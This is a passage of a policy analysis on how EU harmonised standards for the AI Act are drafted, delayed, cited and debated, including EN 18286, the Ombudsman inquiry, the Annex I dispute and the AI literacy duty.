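The Commission then sends the standards bodies a formal request. It made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, about a year before lawmakers adopted the Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, which matched the final law.

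JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society, and join through a national standards body such as Germany's DIN. Seven European Commission officials observe the committee, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they cannot vote and do not write the standards.

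Once the committee has a full draft, it opens a public enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national standards body. The enquiry on the quality management standard began on 30 October 2025 and was the first for an AI Act standard, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. National standards bodies then hold a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 for the quality management standard. Companies can send experts to the committee but have no vote.

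CEN and CENELEC adopted the technical standard EN 18286:2026 on 12 July. It had no special legal status at that point because the Commission still had to check it.

The Commission makes this check using criteria that it agreed with the standards bodies. A standard should fit EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that other people can repeat. It should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The quality management standard is an awkward fit for that last criterion because it is entirely about running a company well, though that is what Article 17 requires.

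If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report by the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. It was also the first harmonised standard of any kind for the AI Act, and apparently still the only one in early December.

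Citation creates the presumption of conformity. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to parts of the Act, so a provider can see what the presumption covers. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### If a provider ignores the standard

No authority can fine a company just for ignoring a standard. Suppose two companies sell hiring tools. One follows EN 18286, and the other uses a quality system it developed years ago for banking software. After a complaint, an authority inspects both.

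The first company can show that it followed the standard. The presumption then "shifts the regulatory burden of proof", according to the European Commission's FAQ, so the authority must show that the company did not comply with Article 17. The second company must explain how its own procedures satisfy each part of that article. If they do, it has complied as fully as the first.

The same applies to requirements for the system itself. A provider that does not use harmonised standards has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. Providers of certain biometric systems may carry out the conformity assessment themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise they have to pay an outside body to do it.

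The presumption of conformity covers only the subject of the standard. A company could fully meet EN 18286, which covers quality management, and still sell a hiring tool that passes over suitable women. The standard would not protect the company against a complaint about that.

### The ten subjects

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects. The table matches each one to the closest project in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. "prEN" marks a draft.

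| Subject | Article | Main European standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In draft in July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias | In draft in July 2026; public comment on the bias standard opened in October |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In draft in July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In draft in July 2026 |
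| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In draft in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In draft in July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | None on the Luxembourg list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In draft in July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In draft in July 2026 |

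CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that its first standard "changes everything". That is an overstatement, because the standard covers only one of ten subjects, and the one least related to how an AI system behaves.

Robustness is the strangest gap. Earlier plans for prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", included a part on accuracy and robustness, but the three parts on the Luxembourg list cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The list includes only major projects, and JTC 21 had 35 standards in development, so work on robustness may well be under way. An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks, but following an international standard brings no presumption of conformity unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

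The Commission has already turned down ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems that many companies had hoped to use to satisfy Article 17. It found that the standard and the Act had different aims and understood "risk" differently. Management standards of this kind focus largely on whether an organisation meets its own objectives, while the Act is meant to prevent harm to people. For example, a hiring tool that rejects suitable women harms them, even though it might never hurt its maker's business.

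JTC 21 also works on subjects outside the Commission's request. EN 18274:2026, already published, sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists. Hiring someone with those competences does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

Another of these projects, prEN 18287, covers how to evaluate the environmental impact of AI. It could be more useful for the Parliament's six principles than most of the requested standards, because the high-risk requirements leave out environmental well-being. If the committee finishes it, the phone company could measure its chatbot's energy use the same way its competitors do. A voluntary code under Article 95 could then set a target for that energy use.

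The first cited standard mostly supports accountability, the one principle that the Parliament left off its list, because Article 17 requires a provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and other staff.

### What a standard can settle

A good technical standard often contains a number that any laboratory can check. The European toy standard, for example, tests for choking hazards with a cylinder about 32 mm wide. If a loose part fits entirely inside it, the toy is not safe for children under three. The test works because small children's throats are much the same size everywhere, and everyone agrees that no improvement to a toy justifies children choking on it.

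Standards for AI can be almost as precise about processes, documents and test methods. A standard on logging could list the events that a hiring tool has to record. One on oversight could have providers plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch. One on accuracy could give the method for calculating the miss rate and its margin of error. Companies would not have to invent their own methods, and authorities could compare products more easily.

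It is much harder to standardise how good a result has to be. Article 9 requires that the risk left after all precautions is "judged to be acceptable". A risk management standard can specify who makes that judgement, what evidence they need and where they record it, but it can hardly specify whether a hiring tool may wrongly reject one suitable applicant in 20. That depends on the job, how often human recruiters make the same mistake, and how much the applicants' interests matter compared with the employer's.

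In a February 2026 white paper, Prandi and colleagues propose that general standards set the processes and the kind of evidence, while additional profiles for each sector set the thresholds. All providers would then report miss rates in the same way, and a profile for cancer screening would specify how low the rate must be. This seems sensible, though it only moves the value judgement to a smaller committee. Doctors and patients might agree on a figure for cancer screening, but employers and trade unions seem less likely to agree on one for hiring.

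The Commission's criteria make the drafters' job harder. Letting each provider choose its own limit in the standard on bias leaves room for arbitrary choices, but setting a limit of, say, five percentage points arguably means interpreting how much inequality EU law tolerates, which is a question for the courts. The drafters could avoid the choice by copying the Act's wording, but the criteria discourage that too.

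Mélanie Gornet warned of this last outcome in a 2025 doctoral thesis, arguing that the trustworthiness standard may largely repeat existing legal and ethical texts. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and their findings lend her warning some support. One of the main problems was the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements, which probably means that some were too general. The review took place before the exceptional measures of late 2025, so the latest drafts may be better.

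Repeating the Act's wording would be a bigger problem in a harmonised standard than in an ethics guideline, because following the standard shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authority. Suppose the standard's section on human oversight only told providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, as the Act already does. A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to its manual and claim to follow the standard, and the authority would have to prove that this was not enough. If the standard required providers to test overseers with planted errors, the provider would at least have to report how many the overseers caught.

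The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite a standard that is too vague. But the later a standard arrives, the harder the Commission will find it to refuse, since providers will have nothing else to rely on.

### How the standards fell behind

M/593 asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC delivered none of them on time.

Part of the reason is that AI is harder to standardise than a product such as a trampoline. Prandi and colleagues mention its random behaviour, its dependence on data, immature methods of evaluation, and changes over a system's lifetime. A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so a single test proves little.

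In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the bodies could publish the standard immediately, without a formal vote. They would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

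This shortcut saves time but gives people outside the committee less influence. Suppose an equality body comments during the enquiry that the bias standard should require separate miss rates for men and women. Normally the committee would have to consider the comment before the vote. Under the shortcut, the comment might not affect the standard until the next version, and providers could meanwhile benefit from a standard that didn't take it into account.

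The standards bodies replied that the measures were temporary, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms. They also promised to start work on the next version immediately after publication. At least one standard, on quality management, still went through a formal vote.

The bodies writing the standards will miss their new target for some of them. Public comment on the bias standard only opened in October 2026, and this stage usually takes about three months.

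Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements, which were originally going to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the annex and a year later to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the requirements apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The Parliament and the Council removed the link to standards and kept those two dates, which now apply.

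Fixed dates were probably the right choice. They let companies plan, and tying the dates to the standards would have given a committee that includes many AI companies some control over when the law regulating them took effect.

The institutions reached a deal in principle on the change on 7 May 2026, according to Arthur Cox. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the high-risk requirements would have started to apply. In its recitals, the Parliament and the Council blame the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

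Even the new dates could be tight. The quality management standard took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. If the bias standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around October 2027, about two months before providers of hiring tools have to comply, though skipping the vote might save a few months. Two months would be enough to update a manual, but not to collect better data and retrain a model. Providers will therefore have to start from the drafts and hope that the final text is similar.

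If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and systems that follow them are also presumed to conform. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, but that it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were not good enough.

The Commission has since proposed changing how the EU makes standards in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. More competition might make CEN and CENELEC faster, but it could also give civil society groups even more committees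 to follow.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission should therefore ensure the process is open and balanced. In its view, a few large companies dominated the committee, JTC 21. The group had reported in January 2025 that, by its own count, 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

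The Commission replied with a different figure, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts in March 2025. It said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The questionnaire was about the working groups, so the counts may not cover the same people, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't easily check this because the results are on an internal platform that requires a login. Even the Commission can see on that platform only which national standards body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

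Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An engineer whose employer pays them to work on a standard three days a week will shape it more than a volunteer who joins a call once a month.

The Commission argued that standards need technical expertise from industry and that companies are their main users. These are fair reasons to include companies on the committee, but not to withhold the companies' names from the public.

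Civil society does have a place in the process. EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests other than big business, and all four follow JTC 21:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it describes contributing to the quality management standard from the beginning.
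- The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several technical discussions.
- The Environmental Coalition on Standards seems mainly to monitor the work, according to the Commission.

The last of these is a pity, because hardly anyone else on the committee has a reason to push for environmental requirements. But the coalition may reasonably prefer to work on batteries or buildings, where EU law already contains environmental duties that a standard can support.

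The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year to cover their work on all kinds of standards, not only AI. The Commission concedes that the organisations still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of people who understand standardisation. They also find it harder to influence the result because much of the work happens separately in each national body.

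Taking part in JTC 21 is easier for a large AI company than for Equinet, the network of equality bodies. The company can treat committee work as part of an engineer's job, and it gains directly if the standard matches what it already does. Equinet has to follow several drafts at once and gets no commercial benefit from any of them.

### Who can read the texts

Harmonised standards used to be available mainly to people who bought them. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have changed their legal status.

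*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as a dispute over crushed stone that a builder had used under a youth centre in Dublin. The building cracked, and the Irish courts had to decide whether the stone met a European standard. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. It also expected the Commission to monitor in detail how such standards are drafted.

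In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free copies of toy safety standards. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards once it has cited them, so anyone should now be able to get EN 18286 from it for free. It argues that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, which have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Selling standards is an important source of income for the national bodies.

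This is a plausible reading of the judgment, but it means that free access starts when the important choices are over. In Germany, the draft quality management standard cost at least €149.80, according to DIN (2026). At that price, ten drafts would cost a small charity about €1,500. The barrier varies by country, since Greece's standards body put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website.

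Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part, so paying would not give outsiders access to the committee's discussions. Under their code of conduct, experts should also not reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for, unless the information is in the official minutes or the people concerned agree. This confidentiality may help experts to speak freely and change their minds, but it also makes it hard for a journalist to find out whether an expert who opposed a limit on bias works for a company that sells hiring tools.

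CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. JTC 21 has its own website, and the trade union confederation coordinates a newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers at the time of the Commission's reply. The website and newsletter are useful for following the timetable, but they don't show which proposals the committee rejected.

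### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked the Commission to answer detailed questions and let her office inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused, partly because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. An employee of a company that makes AI systems could not do so, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy that rule, but it does not justify keeping employers' names secret, since an expert can work for Microsoft, say so publicly and still contribute.

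The Commission also said it would have to assess how publishing the committee's membership and documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. It stressed that both are private organisations that set their own internal rules.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it is working to involve civil society more.

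The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures so important for applying EU law. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days after the decision, she publicly asked the Commission to improve it. Her suggestions are not binding, and she cannot investigate CEN and CENELEC because they are not EU institutions. The Commission has more leverage, since it requests the standards, helps to pay for them and decides whether to cite them. It could, for example, make its next grant conditional on experts naming their employers.

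## One rule for all AI, or rules by risk and sector

The standards committee has a hard job partly because the AI Act calls for common standards for hiring tools, surgical robots and exam software. Critics of the general principles article similarly argued that one duty could not fit every kind of AI. Whether they were right depends on what has to be the same for every system, since a law can set one aim for everybody and still allow different tests and thresholds.

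### One aim, three products

EU safety law has roughly the same aim for toys, lifts and pacemakers, which is to prevent foreseeable faults from injuring anyone, but engineers check this in very different ways for each product.

| Product | Foreseeable fault | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | A child pulls off an eye and swallows it | Pull on the eye | A large eye must hold at 90 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kg |
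| Lift | A rope breaks | Compare the ropes' strength with their load | In a common type of lift, at least 12 times the load |
| Pacemaker | The device stops pacing the heart | Test the battery and electronics, and study patients | No single number: the benefits must outweigh the remaining risks |

None of these thresholds makes sense for the other two products. A heart patient may reasonably accept an implant with a small chance of failure because going without it could be fatal, but no parent would accept a similar risk from a teddy bear.

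Different AI systems can sometimes share a test even when they need different thresholds. An analyst calculates the miss rate the same way for a hiring tool and a cancer classifier, but nobody would set the same limit for both.

The Parliament's general principles article set the same aims for all AI, but it offered different ways to comply and asked for best efforts, so it did not impose a single test or threshold. The requirements for high-risk systems also set common aims and leave most of the detail to standards. This weakens the objection that one size does not fit all. A stronger objection is that nobody had to write tests for low-risk systems, such as the umbrella forecaster.

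### What horizontal rules are good at

A horizontal rule applies to AI in every sector, so lawmakers do not have to predict where people will use it. For example, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine covers chatbots that book funerals as well as those that sell phones. If each sector had its own law, someone would first have to recognize the need for the duty in funeral services.

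Horizontal rules can also give people more equal protection. Suppose faulty software rejects someone for a job and a flat. Under sectoral rules, they might be entitled to an explanation from the employer but not from the landlord, just because one regulator had been more active. Horizontal rules can also reduce paperwork, since a company that sells the same camera software to makers of lifts and toys can prepare one set of documents instead of two.

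These advantages have limits. The same wording can protect people less in some sectors than in others, because a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy means more where an authority knows how to check it. Horizontal laws also have gaps. Banks, for example, have tried to keep credit scoring outside the definition of AI. The argument about one market is weaker for some companies, since a firm that makes only glucose monitors gains little from following the same rules as makers of recruitment software.

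### What sectoral rules are good at

Lift engineers have had more than a century to learn how lifts injure people, so their standards can be specific and inspectors know what to look for. Medical device authorities have similar experience with clinical evidence. Building a new authority that had to learn all of this again would be wasteful.

A sectoral regulator knows most about the dangers its law was written for. A lift inspector can tell whether a door might close on someone's arm, but may not know how to test whether a lift with face recognition fails to recognise residents with dark skin.

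Some uses also have no obvious sectoral law that covers them. Recruitment software, for example, has no inspection regime like the one for lifts. Sectoral rules are therefore much more realistic for AI inside regulated products than for many of the uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring.

A sector can also be too broad a category. Tamponi and colleagues compared two medical image classifiers, one for kidney cancer and one for tuberculosis, which needed different robustness tests. A standard that prescribed one test for all medical imaging would still be too general.

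### Standards in layers

In the 2024 paper *Too broad to handle*, Mélanie Gornet asked whether a focus on sectors could "fix" harmonised standards on AI. A sector focus could certainly supply missing detail, since people who run cancer screening, for example, know which mistakes matter and what evidence doctors trust. It would do less to resolve disagreements about values, such as how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may reject.

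Tamponi and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Horizontal standards would set shared principles and vocabulary. Standards for each domain would list the disturbances a system is likely to face, their causes and possible remedies. The layer below these would be a shared collection of tests, benchmarks and experience from sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out new systems.

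Each layer leaves fewer choices for the next. For the tuberculosis classifier, the top layer would require the maker to state which performance measure must stay stable and under which disturbances. The medical layer would list patient movement, new scanners and different populations as disturbances. The maker could then take a blur test from the shared collection and set a limit suited to a mobile clinic.

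The Commission's own research centre wanted a few horizontal standards, with sectoral provisions only where strictly necessary. It also expected the horizontal standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission allowed for specifications by domain in its first request for standards and asked for at least a range of technical options.

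The plan would be slow to carry out through formal standards. The standards committee has produced one of the ten standards the Commission needs, and separate layers for medicine, education and policing would add years of work. The shared collection could grow faster because companies could contribute to it without a formal vote. But their contributions would only be informative, so a cautious company might prefer a harmonised standard that gave it legal protection, even if that standard was vaguer.

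Lawmakers have since moved a little in this direction. In a recital to the 2026 amending law, they ask the Commission to request standards that build on both the AI Act's standards and those for particular products. A toy maker could then use one document to work out how to comply with both the AI Act and toy safety law.

### The dispute over Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. In 2024, Section A included the laws on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products must meet the Act's requirements directly, as well as those of the product law. Section B includes the laws on cars and aircraft. Very little of the Act applies directly to these products. Instead, the Commission takes the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product laws.

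In March 2026 the Parliament voted to move everything in Section A to Section B. Industry had campaigned for this, and 48 trade associations signed a joint letter that month. Each side accused the other of misunderstanding what would happen to the safeguards.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's European trade association, supports the move, arguing that manufacturers should have one way to comply instead of two overlapping ones. For example, the same software update might count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act but not as a "significant change" under medical device law. Only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek approval to check AI under the Act, so a manufacturer whose usual certifier was not among them would have to find another.

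MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* adds the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already show that the software works clinically and monitor it after sale. The association, which represents medical technology companies, thinks a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check.

These concerns are reasonable, but the industry's paper overstates some of them. It describes two separate conformity procedures that cannot be merged, then acknowledges a few pages later that the Act already places its requirements inside the product law's procedure. It also contrasts medical device law, which accepts risks justified by a clinical benefit, with the AI Act, which it says minimises all risk. The Act does require providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but it allows a remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable".

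DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that the two-track system would cost €31 billion over five years also needs careful reading. The association said this figure covered 2.2 million manufacturers. It also estimated that a firm with 50 employees that adds an AI safety component would pay almost €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. With five annual payments, that firm would pay about €1.35 million in total, so about 23,000 such firms, roughly 1% of the 2.2 million, would account for the entire €31 billion. Most manufacturers would presumably pay little or nothing. The move would also save less than €31 billion, because the association insists that every high-risk obligation would remain.

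Opponents included consumer groups, doctors, trade unions and companies that test products. TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of German inspection companies, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The TIC Council, which represents testing companies, warned of a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. The German Trade Union Confederation worried about people who work beside robots.

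*Medical AI at Risk* (Van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu, 2026), a paper published by the campaign group Health Action International, made the same argument about patients. It warned that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning.

DIGITALEUROPE replied that the figure of 11 out of 12 described the existing laws, and that the Commission would add AI requirements after the move. That is a fair answer if the Commission has a firm duty and a deadline. Without them, a manufacturer could wait years after one law stopped applying for the other to be updated. The five-to-ten-year estimate may be too pessimistic, though, since the Parliament wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, which are much quicker than amending 12 laws in full.

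Both camps also had money at stake. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that inspection companies earn more when the law requires outside checks. The association denied wanting to eliminate any conformity assessment, but it predicted that more manufacturers could assess their own products under the new system. For some products, then, the dispute was partly about whether anyone outside the manufacturer would check the AI.

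### What lawmakers decided

The adopted law moves only machinery to Section B. The other 11 laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, stay in Section A.

Lawmakers also required the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, the firm duty that the opponents had feared would be missing. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data, oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, monitoring and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

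This is a decent compromise, but it does not fully resolve the trade unions' worry. The provisions the Commission must copy do not include Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers. One of these duties requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A factory that installs an AI-controlled robot may therefore be exempt from that duty unless another law imposes it or the robot also has a use on the Act's separate high-risk list.

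For products that stay in Section A, lawmakers tried to reduce duplication in other ways. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where a product law already protects people at least as well as a requirement in the AI Act. It may then limit that requirement, provided it does not lower the overall level of protection. This is sensible because the Commission has to show that two requirements overlap before limiting one.

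Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". It covers software that stops lift doors from closing on someone, but not software that only shortens the wait for a lift. Anything whose failure would endanger people still counts, even if its maker calls it something else.

Bodies approved under the product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months, to relieve the shortage of certifiers. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules apply to products, so it will mostly help manufacturers who start early. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". That seems too harsh for machinery, since the rules will now be in a different law, but it is more accurate for toy makers, who mainly get more time and a promise of less duplication.

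Medical devices could still follow machinery. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the medical device laws that would also amend Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the change would exempt AI devices from most of the Act's requirements. After the May deal on the AI Act left these devices in the high-risk tier, the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the dispute to continue mainly over this revision (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

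The Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The German inspection association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. That will depend heavily on whether the final law gives the Commission the same kind of list and deadline as for machinery.

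### What happened to AI literacy

The AI literacy duty is the best available test of how a single rule for all AI works. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee proposed it alongside the general principles, and it has bound providers and deployers of all kinds of AI since February 2025.

The original Article 4 of the AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The 2026 version requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under both versions, companies must consider their employees' knowledge and experience, how the system is used, and whom the system affects. The 2026 version adds that companies don't have to guarantee a particular level of literacy.

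Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit everyone. Citing unspecified data, they added that it burdened small firms in particular. But the old duty was less strict than they suggested, because the words "to their best extent" already excused a company that had made a serious effort and failed. Lawmakers weakened the duty partly because companies experienced it, or at least described it, as stricter than it was.

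Uncertainty probably explains some of this. The umbrella company could not tell from the word "sufficient" whether its one analyst needed a course, a short talk or nothing. An unsure lawyer will often recommend the course. The general principles article would have created the same uncertainty for each of its six principles.

The new version reduces it by requiring less and providing more help. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the board of member states' representatives must recommend common objectives. The umbrella company could now reasonably give its analyst an hour to read about the limits of forecasts. A bank that gave recruiters a hiring tool with no explanation would still be in breach. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will also have to meet the stricter requirement in Article 26 to have competent, trained people oversee the tool.

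There is little evidence on whether the duty made anyone better at using AI. National authorities were only due to start enforcing it in August 2026, days after lawmakers had softened it. Companies bought and offered plenty of training, but attendance does not show that a recruiter became better at spotting a bad recommendation. An employer could test this by planting errors in the recommendations and checking whether recruiters catch them, a method that works for testing overseers.

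### Other ways to divide the rules

The EU already treats general-purpose models separately. The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, divides duties by technology and risk instead of by sector. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Providers therefore do not have to predict every use of their models, and experts can write about problems that a hiring regulator is unlikely to understand, such as dangerous biological knowledge.

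The code remains voluntary. Lawmakers noted in the amending law that codes of practice have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity. Companies can still use an approved code to show how they meet their duties. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories have published safety frameworks, but OpenAI and Anthropic had such frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to know how much difference the code made. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026.

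The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, instead placed duties on states in its 2024 convention on AI. The convention's principles resemble the Parliament's six, but they include accountability and leave out environmental well-being. States that ratify the convention are bound by these principles and must adopt measures suited to the severity and probability of harm. The convention itself would not give the phone company any duties to its customers.

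This makes broad wording easier to defend, because a government can turn a principle into specific laws and a phone company cannot. It also makes the convention easier to satisfy on paper, because states have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies and may point to laws they already have. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention on the day it opened, but signing it does not show that any AI system has changed. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it.

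Italy put general principles into national law in September 2025 with Law 132, which refers to transparency, proportionality, accuracy, non-discrimination and sustainability, among others. The law also states that it creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. Very similar wording made the Parliament's article hard to interpret.

The clearest duties in the Italian law are narrow. Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI, employers must inform workers, and doctors must make the final decision about treatment. People who cause unjust harm by spreading deep fakes without consent can go to prison for one to five years. A lawyer knows whether they have told a client about AI, and a court can check, but it is harder to see how a court would decide whether the lawyer's software was proportionate.

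Britain relied most heavily on existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest decisions. It gave them no legal force and asked regulators to apply them within their own fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator with comprehensive responsibility.

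The best evidence for the British approach also comes from recruitment. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reported on its audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them.

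That result is more concrete than anything voluntary pledges in the EU have produced. But the regulator was applying data protection law, which already bound these companies before the government wrote its five principles. That law also gave the regulator powers to act if the companies refused to change.
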